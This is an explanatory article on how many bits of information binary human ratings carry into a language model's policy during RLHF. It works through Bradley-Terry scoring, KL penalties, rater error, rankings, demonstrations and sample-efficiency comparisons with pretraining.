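# How much information binary ratings carry into a policy

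## Ratings, policies and bits: what the question means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's ratings of its output. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to continue text, to make them more helpful, accurate or safe. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, or reads a single response and gives it a thumbs up or down. Each rating has only two possible values, so the question is how much information a model can learn from it. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures this information in bits.

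### From a rating to a changed model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a data set of people's choices between the responses of different language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. If the rater picks the GPT-4 answer, the data set gains a row with the prompt, the two responses and a label, and only the label comes from the rater. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) writes the label as 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The GPT-4 answer is the second response here, so the label is 0, whether the rater liked the answer because it was correct, because it was long or because it was cautious.

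What happens to the 0 next depends on the training method. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define RLHF as three connected processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the policy against that reward model. The policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the model turns a prompt into a response. The reward model is a second network, often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score r. To fit it, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

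P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Responses with equal scores have an even chance of winning. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data set as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probability of any label. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged, so a developer doesn't need to know the absolute level of the scores.

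The developer then trains the policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and E is the average over both. The reference policy π_ref is the model before training on ratings. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β is a positive number the developer chooses to set the weight of the penalty on that distance. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy can drift towards responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

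In the exact solution, the odds of response A against response B are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Suppose the reference policy gives only the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers, equally often, and the Ramaphosa answer scores two points higher. With β = 1, the odds become 7.4 to 1, so the new policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 88% of the time. With β = 0.5, they become 55 to 1, or 98%.

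Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It scores a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability. A DPO step on the row above pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the other's down, with a weight that depends on how badly the current policy orders the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the outset and 0.05 once the preferred answer's score leads by three points, so the same label can cause a sizeable update or hardly any. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), learns from a thumbs up or thumbs down on single responses, so it needs no pairs.

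### The quantities, with numbers

Gaining information means ruling out possibilities. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) defines one bit as the information gained by ruling out half of the probability, so learning that an event with probability p has occurred gives log2(1/p) bits. In the paper's example, half the marbles in an urn are blue. Someone draws a marble, puts it back, draws again, and reports that neither was blue. The
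probability of that was one in four, so the report gives 2 bits.

"Bit" also has an older, more mechanical sense, that of a binary digit. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credited the word to J. W. Tukey as a contraction of "binary digit", and a relay with two positions stores one. Pinkard and Waller compare a binary digit to a litre bottle, which may hold only half a litre of water. A label always takes up one binary digit, however much information it carries.

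Entropy is the average number of bits in the outcome of a random variable, or equivalently the average number of binary digits the best code needs to record it. A draw from an urn with four equally common colours has an entropy of 2 bits. If the colours have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits, because the best code uses only one digit for the most common colour. The entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p is written h(p). For example, h(0.5) = 1 bit and h(0.9) = 0.47 bits.

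Mutual information is the average amount by which observing one variable lowers the entropy of another. In the South African president example, let the target be whatever the rater is trying to convey. Suppose the learner starts out thinking the rater is equally likely to want correct, long, cautious or short answers, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. Assuming for now that raters never make mistakes, a rater who wants short answers would pick "Jacob Zuma", and a rater who wants any of the other three would pick the Ramaphosa answer. If the rater picks Ramaphosa, three possibilities remain, which is log2 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If the rater picks Zuma, no uncertainty remains. The rater picks Ramaphosa with probability 3/4, so on average 1.19 bits remain, and the mutual information between target and label is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

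Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that one use of a channel can deliver. As Roweis (2006) notes in *Channel Capacity*, the user of a channel cannot change its error probabilities but can change what goes into it, so capacity is the maximum over possible input distributions. Shannon's own example was a teletype with 32 symbols, which can convey up to 5 bits per symbol, or less if the source does not make full use of them. A label has two symbols, so its capacity is 1 bit if raters make no errors. The president question delivered less than that. A better pair would be a short, correct, confident answer and a long, wrong, cautious one. Two of the four wishes would favour each answer, so the label would deliver the full bit.

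The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average, over outcomes y drawn from P, of log2(P(y)/Q(y)). In the example with two equally common answers, the policy that gives the Ramaphosa answer 88% of the time is 0.47 bits from the reference policy, the one at 98% is 0.87 bits away, and one that always gave it would be 1 bit away. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, and the divergence is infinite if P ever produces something that Q never does. Machine-learning papers often use natural logarithms and report the result in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

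Mutual information is an average KL divergence, an identity that Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) use in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*. For ratings, it is the average divergence between the learner's beliefs about the target after seeing the label and its beliefs before. The change in a belief about the rater is easy to confuse with the change in a policy because KL divergence measures both, but the two amounts need not be equal.

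The last tool is the data-processing inequality. If X affects Z only through Y, then Z contains no more information about X than Y does. This holds even when the processing is random, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) makes explicit. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states the practical consequence: "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data."

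In their KTO experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues split n comparisons into 2n single ratings, a thumbs up for each winner and a thumbs down for each loser. KTO trained on the ratings matched or beat DPO trained on the comparisons, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The split doubled the number of data points but added no information, because anyone could compute the ratings from the comparisons. If the comparisons held 800 bits about what the raters wanted, the ratings held at most 800. Any advantage of KTO on those data must have come from how the method used them, and Ethayarajh and colleagues credit the assumptions built into the loss function.

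### The path from target to behaviour

Ratings fit Shannon's picture of communication fairly well. In that picture, the engineer ignores what a message means and considers only that it is one of a set of possible messages. Here the target is the message, the rater is the transmitter, and the training algorithm is the receiver. An important difference is that a telegraph engineer designs the code, while a rater can only answer the question that someone else has picked.

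The number of bits also depends on the set of possible messages. Lu and colleagues observe that the entropy of a complex environment is typically infinite or far too large to learn, so they have the learner pursue a narrower learning target that takes a finite number of bits. For example, a game-playing program that faces one of eight known games needs at most 3 bits to identify which. Similarly, "what people value" has no useful bit count, but the question of which of eight styles a rater wants does, and the count depends on what the learner already thought likely.

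*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) divides the rater into two stages, one from what people truly want to a judgement and one from the judgement to the feedback they give. With the training added, the whole chain runs:

target → rater's judgement → label → update → behaviour

Each arrow can lose information about the target, but none can add any. Tired raters may misjudge how well an answer fits what they want. Raters who think one answer is far better, mainly because it is correct, must express the preference, its strength and the reason in a single binary mark. *The Alignment Bottleneck* treats the limited thinking that goes into the judgement as often a tighter constraint than the mark itself. Replacing the rater with an AI judge adds another stage, because the judge's labels reflect its own preferences and inform the learner about people's preferences only to the extent that the two correlate.

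The reward for a response is one number, but the gradient, the list of adjustments to the model's weights, is very long. In a debate collected in the blog post *sft v rl* (2025), Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora discussed whether the update might therefore carry an amount of information that grows with the length of the response. The chain helps answer this question. The training program computes the gradient from the current weights, the prompt, the responses and the label. Information about the target cannot grow with response length, because only the label depends on what the rater wants. The rest of the information in the gradient is about text that the model produced itself.

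This holds only while the label is the rater's only means of influencing the policy. Casper and colleagues describe projects in which raters held open-ended conversations with the model, and people who write the prompts can convey far more than a yes or no. The limit also applies only when each response gets a single rating. Susan Zhang remarked in the same debate that rewards for intermediate steps or individual tokens (the chunks of text a language model handles one at a time) would let the information grow with the length of the response.

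### Three different counts

People arguing about ratings often conflate three quantities, all measured in bits. The first is the information the labels carry about the target. The second is the description length of the change, which is the number of bits needed to specify the new policy in a code fixed before the labels are seen. The third is the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy.

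For example, a model's responses might be prose or verse, long or short, formal or casual, and English or French. Before collecting any ratings, a developer lists eight possible changes, each of which fixes one feature at one setting ("always verse", "always short" and so on) and leaves the others alone. Naming one of the eight takes 3 bits. The model currently writes verse in one response out of 1,024. The developer shows a rater a prose answer and a verse answer that are otherwise alike, and has no idea which one the rater will prefer. The rater picks verse, and the developer trains the model to always write verse.

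The label carried 1 bit because it decided between two equally likely wishes. Specifying the change takes 3 bits. The other two bits came from the developer's choice of pair, which singled out verse from length, tone and language. The new policy differs from the old one by log2 1,024 = 10 bits on each response, or 500 bits over fifty independent prompts. If the rater had picked prose, the label would still have carried 1 bit and the change would still have taken 3 bits to specify, but the policy would have moved by about 0.0014 bits per response.

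Much of the puzzlement about training on ratings comes from comparing the information in the labels with the size of the change in the model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the puzzle for reinforcement learning in general. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and every token yields an error to learn from. Reinforcement learning may yield a single mark for success or failure after a response of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Spread over 100,000 tokens, one bit comes to 0.00001 bits per token. Reinforcement learning does supply little information about the target per token, but that alone implies little about how far the policy moves. Rishabh Agarwal argued in the 2025 debate that a bit confirming a solution the model finds once in a million tries should change the weights more than a bit confirming a one-in-ten solution. A policy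 that always produced the rare solution would lie about 20 bits from the old one, compared with 3.3 bits for the common solution.

Bits can also measure optimisation, which adds to the confusion. The essay *Measuring Optimization Power* defines bits of optimisation as roughly the logarithm of how improbable an equally good outcome would be under random selection. If the reference policy is the random process and the rater wants verse, the switch to verse also scores 10 bits on this scale. In a 2023 exchange on the forum LessWrong, one participant asked how many bits of optimisation a single bit of observation can allow. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) reports that the answer was "arbitrarily many", and that the proof used a rule that, like a lock, checks the first bits of an action against what the agent has observed. This is consistent with the data-processing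 inequality, which limits what a learner can know about the target but not how much changes when the learner acts on that knowledge.

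## Why one label carries at most one bit

One binary label adds at most 1 bit of information about the target. The label can take only two values, so it carries at most 1 bit. The response being rated adds no further information, because the model produces it with no access to the target beyond what its current weights and the prompt already reflect. By the data-processing inequality, training cannot extract more information about the target than the data contain.

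### The proof

T is the target, Y is the response (or pair of responses), L is the label and G is the resulting update. The training program has the prompt and the current weights, so we treat both as known. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, H(A) is the entropy of A, and a vertical bar means "once the learner knows". For example, H(L | Y) is the uncertainty about the label that remains after the learner sees the response.

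1. The program computes G from Y and L, so G cannot contain more about T than Y and L do together: I(G; T) ≤ I(Y, L; T).
2. The learner can take in the response and then the label, and the two amounts add up: I(Y, L; T) = I(Y; T) + I(L; T | Y).
3. The model sampled Y with no access to T, so I(Y; T) = 0.
4. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so I(L; T | Y) = H(L | Y) − H(L | Y, T). Entropy is never negative, so this is at most H(L | Y).
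5. L has two possible values, so H(L | Y) is at most 1 bit.

In the South African president example, the raters made no errors, so there was nothing to subtract in step 4 and the label carried its full entropy of 0.81 bits.

A label's entropy is an upper bound on the information it carries, and errors by real raters reduce the information below that bound. The amount to subtract is H(L | Y, T), the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if the learner knew exactly what the rater wanted. For a rater who flips a coin, this is the full bit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that a label can be equally likely to take either value, and so have the highest possible entropy, yet carry no information about which response is better.

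Training uses many labels, and after the first update the model's next response depends on the target through the first label. The same five steps of the proof still apply if we treat the new weights and all earlier labels as known. Each label adds at most 1 bit to what the earlier ones supplied, so n labels carry at most n bits. This remains true if someone chooses each comparison based on previous answers. Xing's limit on how reliably a learner can identify a reward function also covers such adaptive choices, because it sums the information in each label given the history.

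### What fails without the premises

Suppose a question has 1,024 equally likely answers. A developer who knows the right one writes it out, gives it a thumbs up and trains the model on it. The model has gained 10 bits from a single rated response. The rating carried no information, since it would have been positive whatever the answer was. Someone who knew the right answer chose the response, so all 10 bits came from the response and step 3 no longer holds. Information also enters this way, on a smaller scale, when raters edit an answer before approving it, or when a developer who knows the raters' tastes decides which answer appears first.

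A model that is good at arithmetic does not breach step 3, even though it gives right answers far more often than chance. Its skill is already in the weights, and we count only information added to them. T stands for whatever is still uncertain given the weights and the prompt, and the random draw that selects the response is independent of T.

Step 5 gives a higher limit when a label has more than two possible values. A five-star rating can carry at most log2 5 = 2.32 bits. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' responses, 31% of the votes in Xing's data were ties. If the rest split evenly, this three-way vote has an entropy of 1.58 bits. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry up to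 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

Decision times can also give a learner information that a binary label lacks, without an extra button for raters. Xing analysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two bars lay closer to a given angle. The choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. The time people took to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. They averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the easiest pairs. The task tested vision, not preferences between texts, but rating platforms usually log decision times too.

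### A gradient with billions of coordinates

The gradient computed from one label carries at most one bit about the rater's preferences, however many entries it has, because only the label depends on what the rater wants.

In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update is

G = (L − b) · ∇ log π(Y)

where ∇ log π(Y) is the direction in weight space that makes the response Y more probable, and b is a baseline, such as the average label so far. Take b = 0.5. A thumbs up (L = 1) moves the weights half a unit along that direction, and a thumbs down (L = 0) moves them half a unit the opposite way. The program can work out the direction before the rater has even read the response. However many coordinates the update has, only two versions of it are possible, and anyone with a copy of the weights and the response could rebuild it from one binary digit.

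The same reasoning applies to a whole training run. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of efficient fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained on 5.3 million responses, and counts one bit for each. Given the starting weights, prompts, code and random seeds, a file of those 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte, would in principle be enough to reproduce every weight of the final model.

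*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) makes the corresponding point about the text that the model generates during training. It argues that each round's responses add new randomness but, without the rewards, contain no useful signal for getting better at the task. That is right for a rater's tastes but slightly too strong for mathematics, where the problem already determines its answer. A model could in principle improve by working longer on the problem and checking its attempts against each other. The one-bit ceiling applies to information from outside the model, not to what the model can work out from what it already has.

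### Guessing a symbol

Most labels carry well under 1 bit. For example, if a question has V equally likely answers and an infallible checker marks the model's guess right or wrong, the guess is right with probability 1/V, so the label carries h(1/V) bits. That is 1 bit for V = 2, 0.47 bits for V = 10 and 0.08 bits for V = 100.

When a model guesses among a hundred equally likely answers, a right guess is worth log2 100 = 6.64 bits because it identifies the answer. But this happens once in a hundred tries, so it contributes only 0.066 bits to the average. A wrong guess happens 99 times in a hundred and rules out one answer, which is worth 0.0145 bits. The average is therefore 0.081 bits per guess, while telling the model the answer would give it all 6.64 bits.

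If the model never repeats a wrong guess, each label carries more information than the last. After 98 failures two candidates remain, and the next label carries a full bit. On average the model needs about 50 labels to collect the 6.64 bits, or 0.13 bits per label. Someone who could ask "is it among the first fifty?" and keep halving the list would need at most seven yes-or-no answers. Both games use binary answers, but the guessing game is slower because each guess tests only one candidate.

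The information a label carries depends on how often the model succeeds, whatever the task. Ord notes that a pass-or-fail label carries the most information, 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% or 99% it carries 0.08 bits, so a developer who wants to raise reliability from 99% to 99.9% gets very little information from each attempt. An even split is a good sign only if the checker is reliable, because raters who can't tell two responses apart also produce labels that split evenly.

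### Groups of responses

Developers often have the model try the same prompt several times. Thinking Machines used 32 attempts per problem in its experiments on about 10,000 maths problems. Counting one bit per attempt, it gave 320,000 bits as a simple estimate of how much information the model had to absorb over the whole training run.

For problems with one right answer, that estimate is too high. Suppose the 32 attempts give 32 different answers. The labels can then form only 33 patterns, because either one of the answers is right or none is, so they carry at most log2 33 ≈ 5.04 bits. In general, K attempts at such a problem carry at most log2(K+1) bits about the answer. With 32 attempts per problem, this lowers the total for 10,000 problems from 320,000 bits to about 50,000.

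The labels usually carry even less than this, because attempts repeat and the patterns are not equally likely. If the 32 attempts contain only three distinct answers, only four patterns are possible, so the labels carry at most 2 bits. If all 32 differ but the right answer is equally likely to be any of 100, the labels carry 2.5 bits, because 32 failures is by far the most likely result.

The training method can then lose some of the information in the labels. Thinking Machines subtracted each group's average reward from the reward of every attempt in that group. If all 32 attempts fail or all 32 succeed, every difference is zero and the weights don't change, so the update doesn't reflect which of the two happened.

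Morris and colleagues give a looser limit for K attempts, K times the entropy of one reward, which is at most K bits. This is the right limit when several responses can be good at once. Suppose a model writes eight jokes about different subjects, and the learner thinks the rater has an even chance of liking each one, whatever the rater thinks of the others. Then all 256 patterns of thumbs up and thumbs down are equally likely, and the eight labels carry 8 bits. The labels carry less if a rater who likes one joke is more likely to like the next. Eight attempts at a maths problem also produce eight labels, but the limit there is log2 9 = 3.17 bits.

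### Rankings

Labels also carry less than one bit each, on average, when a rater ranks several responses and the developer splits the ranking into pairs. Nine responses form 36 pairs, so one ranking yields 36 labels. But nine responses can be ordered in only 9! = 362,880 ways, so the 36 labels together carry at most log2 362,880 ≈ 18.5 bits, or about half a bit each.

The missing bits are those the learner could have inferred from other labels. If A beats B and B beats C, a consistent ranking must put A above C, so the third label adds nothing. Three labels on three responses can form eight patterns, two of which are cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse). A ranking excludes both cycles, which leaves six patterns, or 2.58 bits. For K responses, the limit is log2(K!) bits. Picking only the best of nine responses gives at most log2 9 = 3.17 bits, so ranking all nine can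 give nearly six times as much information.

A rater who judged all 36 pairs separately could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the labels could then carry more than 18.5 bits. Xing found such cycles in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models, where no assignment of one score to each model fitted the votes to within sampling error. But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise. The votes also pooled many people and prompts, so some of the cycles may come from mixing different tastes. On this evidence, a developer who replaces separate judgements with a ranking loses almost none of the information a rater would have expressed.

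### Demonstrations against labels

A person can write a good response instead of rating the model's attempts. Let a be the fraction of the model's own samples that would succeed. If the learner had no reason to think any sample more likely to be good than another, then seeing a response known to be good has probability a and carries log2(1/a) bits. In the guessing game, a is 1/V, so being told the answer carries log2 V bits.

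| Share of samples that succeed | Bits in the label on one attempt | Bits in one demonstration | Bits per attempt if sampling finds the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 | 0.066 |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | 10 | 0.0100 |

At a success rate of one in a thousand, a demonstration carries as much information as about 870 labels. At one in two, it carries as much as one label. At higher success rates it carries less than one label, because failures are then rarer and more informative, and a demonstration never shows a failure.

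Developers can also get demonstrations by sampling from the model until an attempt succeeds and training on the successes, but this loses the whole advantage of written demonstrations over labels. At a success rate of one in a thousand, each success takes a thousand attempts on average, all of which must be checked, so its 10 bits come to 0.01 bits per attempt. Using the labels directly would give slightly more, since they also record which attempts failed. Sampling for successes yields at most 0.53 bits per attempt at any success rate. A written demonstration is valuable because its author has already done the searching, using knowledge the model lacks.

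Most of the text in a demonstration has nothing to do with why it is good. A 500-token solution might contain 1,500 bits of wording that the model could not have predicted, of which 10 distinguish passing solutions from failing ones. Morris and colleagues argue that a model learning to imitate the solution cannot separate those 10 bits from the rest, so it has to treat every token as equally informative.

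### Bits per unit of computation

Reading a token in pretraining and generating one in reinforcement learning take roughly the same number of arithmetic operations, so bits per token is a rough measure of bits per unit of computation. If anything, it overstates the efficiency of reinforcement learning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out that memory speed limits how fast a model can write long text, so generating a token takes longer in practice than reading one.

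Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares how many bits per token a model can learn from text and from pass/fail labels. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most that a token of text can teach a model. The figure falls to about 11 once the model knows how common each token is, and is nearer 3 for most of pretraining, because context makes the next token fairly predictable. The reasoning models of 2025 wrote well over 10,000 tokens on a competition maths problem before receiving a pass or a fail, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that would take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses at a million tokens per attempt, or less than 0.000001 bits per token. The ratio falls further for longer tasks, and Ord cites Steve Newman's remark that a model trained on month-long work would progress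 slowly, at one bit of learning per month.

Ratings of ordinary chat responses carry more information per token than this, because the responses are short. A rater who compares two 300-token answers supplies up to 1 bit per 600 tokens. Pretraining on 600 tokens at 3 bits each would supply 1,800 bits, so the difference is a factor of about two thousand, far less than a million.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds a second factor, the number of bits per attempt, which depends on the success rate. Ord's figures mostly concern the number of attempts per unit of computation, and multiplying the two factors gives the bits per unit of computation. Suppose that every tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, as the scaling laws of pretraining suggest. A model that improves from one success in 100,000 to one in ten then uses three-quarters of its computation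 while its success rate is below 1%, where a label carries less than 0.08 bits. At a 1% success rate, a million-token task yields 0.08 bits, nearly forty million times less than pretraining yields from the same number of tokens.

Patel concludes that pretraining must raise the success rate to a reasonable level before reinforcement learning can do much. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* disputes that low information per token makes the method weak, but agrees with Patel about the success rate. It gives this as a reason developers have added "mid-training", a stage in which the model reads text that resembles the behaviour they intend to reward later.

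Ord qualifies his argument. His figures are ceilings, and a model may learn less than that in either kind of training, so a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee more learning. Scores for partial success could raise the amount of information per attempt. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly ever does. Ord accepts that the argument may be much weaker than it first appears, but he still expects a ratio of a million to have practical effects. His best guess is that the effect is a lack of breadth, with reinforcement learning making a model very good at the tasks that developers train it on and doing less for everything else.

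A fixed shortage of bits per token cannot explain how reinforcement learning scales. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used OpenAI's benchmark data to compare two ways of applying computation to reasoning models. Matching the gain from 100 times more computation when the model is used typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. This is a difference in the slope of performance against the logarithm of computation. If every bit required 10,000 times as much computation, the whole curve would shift sideways, but its slope would stay the same. A shortage that worsens during training could flatten the slope. For instance, if responses lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many steps, and ten times as many labels.

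## How rater error and lopsided pairs shrink the bit

A label delivers its full bit only if the rater makes no mistakes and the learner has no idea which response will win. Suppose instead that the rater picks the wrong response with probability p, whatever the pair. The cause may be poor judgement or a slip of the finger, and p covers both. A learner who knew the target would still have h(p) bits of uncertainty about the label, and subtracting them from the maximum of 1 bit gives the capacity:

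C = 1 − h(p)

| Error rate p | Capacity in bits | Labels per bit, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 34 |
| 45% | 0.0072 | 138 |
| 50% | 0 | – |

Capacity falls fastest when errors are rare. Raising the error rate p from 0% to 10% loses 0.47 bits, while raising it from 30% to 40% loses only 0.09. Near 50%, capacity is about 2.9 × (½ − p)², so halving the gap between the error rate and 50% leaves about a quarter of the information. Capacity rises again past 50%, and a learner who knows that a rater is always wrong gets a full bit from each rating.

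A label carries some information at any error rate below 50%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports results consistent with this. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones, but dropping them made the model worse. Dropping labels from the workers who agreed least with others didn't help either.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A preference data set doesn't record which answers were right, so researchers can't calculate p directly from it. They usually publish how often two raters agree instead. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, the raters who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement for people comparing language-model responses, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report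 Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% for experts comparing research reports.

It is tempting to read 73% agreement as 73% accuracy, which would make a label worth 0.16 bits. But when two raters disagree, usually only one of them is wrong. If each is right with probability q, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If two raters are each right with probability q and err independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Solving for q gives (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. For 73% agreement, q is 84%, and the label is worth 0.36 bits, more than twice the 0.16 bits it would be worth if q were 73%.

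| Agreement | Bits if this were accuracy | Accuracy of two independent raters | Bits at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 0.017 | 69% | 0.11 |
| 71.4% | 0.14 | 83% | 0.34 |
| 73% | 0.16 | 84% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 89% | 0.49 |

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If raters are instead always right on 46% of pairs and guess at random on the other 54%, they still agree 73% of the time, but their accuracy is also 73%. As long as errors are independent and raters do no worse than chance on any pair, 73% agreement is consistent with any accuracy from 73% to 84%. In this example, the average label carries 0.46 bits if the learner can distinguish the easy pairs from the guessed ones, and 0.16 bits if it can't.

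*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its 71.4% as a practical limit on how accurate any model trained on the labels can be. By the same reasoning, that limit holds only in the extreme case where experts either know the answer or guess. If all pairs were equally hard, a perfect model would match a single expert's label 83% of the time. The paper's model, at 65.7%, may therefore have more room to improve than the 71.4% figure suggests.

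Some disagreement isn't error. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, three pairs of raters agreed on the better response 61.2%, 62.6% and 49.1% of the time. The last figure is close to 50%, the lowest expected agreement that independent errors alone can produce, so those two raters' labels gave essentially no information about each other. The two also differed most in age, sex and mental-health history. If they wanted different things, each rater's labels could still carry plenty of information about that rater's preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found many disagreements in two data sets even after excluding cases in which every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference, so near-ties can't be the whole explanation.

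Asking the same person twice removes differences in taste between raters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. If their errors were independent and the pairs equally hard, each choice would match the rater's own preference 80% of the time and carry 0.28 bits about it. Raters repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had called one response "much better" and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also found that the typical rater in two larger data sets scored similar prompts inconsistently.

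### Near-ties and foregone conclusions

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rater's error rate, meaning how often they pick the lower-scored response, falls as the gap in score widens. At a gap of 0.2, the rater picks the better response 55% of the time, and the label gives a learner 0.007 bits about which response is better. At a gap of 5, the rater picks the better response 99.3% of the time, and the label gives 0.94 bits.

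That second figure assumes the learner didn't know the winner in advance. If the learner did know, the label could only tell it about the size of the gap, and would tell it very little. Suppose a learner knows that A beats B but thinks the gap is equally likely to be 5 or 8. B would win once in 149 comparisons if the gap were 5 and once in about 2,980 if it were 8. Nearly every label is "A" either way, so a label carries on average 0.0025 bits about the gap.

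Comparing A with a different response would fix this. If a third response C is known to lead B by 6.5 points, then A is either 1.5 points behind C or 1.5 points ahead. With the same rater and the same kind of question, a comparison of A with C carries 0.31 bits, over a hundred times as much as a comparison with B.

Statisticians measure this sensitivity with Fisher information, which is large when a small change in the unknown quantity noticeably changes the probabilities of the data. For a yes-or-no outcome of probability s, it is the squared slope of s divided by s(1 − s). The slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is itself s(1 − s), so the Fisher information about the gap is

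s²(1 − s)² / (s(1 − s)) = s(1 − s)

With n labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n·s(1 − s)).

| Gap | Win probability s | Bits about which is better, if unknown | Fisher information s(1 − s) | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 | 0.0066 | 600 |
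| 8 | 99.97% | 0.996 | 0.00034 | 11,900 |

The two measures move in opposite directions because at a tie there is no better response to identify, but the label is most sensitive to small changes in the gap. Finding the winner of a near-tie still takes many labels. At a gap of 0.1, it takes about 1,600 to bring the standard error down to half the gap. However, a learner that picks the wrong response there loses only 0.1 points of reward. Mistakes about large gaps can lose more, and they are hard to detect in comparisons with weak opponents.

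*Reviving The Classics* (2025) gives a version of this result for reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. The factor s(1 − s) multiplies a term that grows with the difference between the two responses' features. The most useful pair therefore has an uncertain winner and very different features, which matters when choosing comparisons by expected information gain.

### Why the bounds grew exponentially

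Theorists who study RLHF ask how many labels guarantee a policy within ε of the best reward. The usual proof first shows that the learner predicts win probabilities well, because labels test those directly. It then converts errors in probability into errors in reward by dividing by the slope of the curve that maps reward gaps to win probabilities. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) proves that for reward gaps up to R, this slope lies between 1/(3 + e^R) and 1/4. An error of one percentage point in a win probability can therefore correspond to a reward error of up to (3 + e^R)/100. This bound is 1.5 for R = 5 and 30 for R = 8, though in the second case the limits on the rewards would keep the error below 30.

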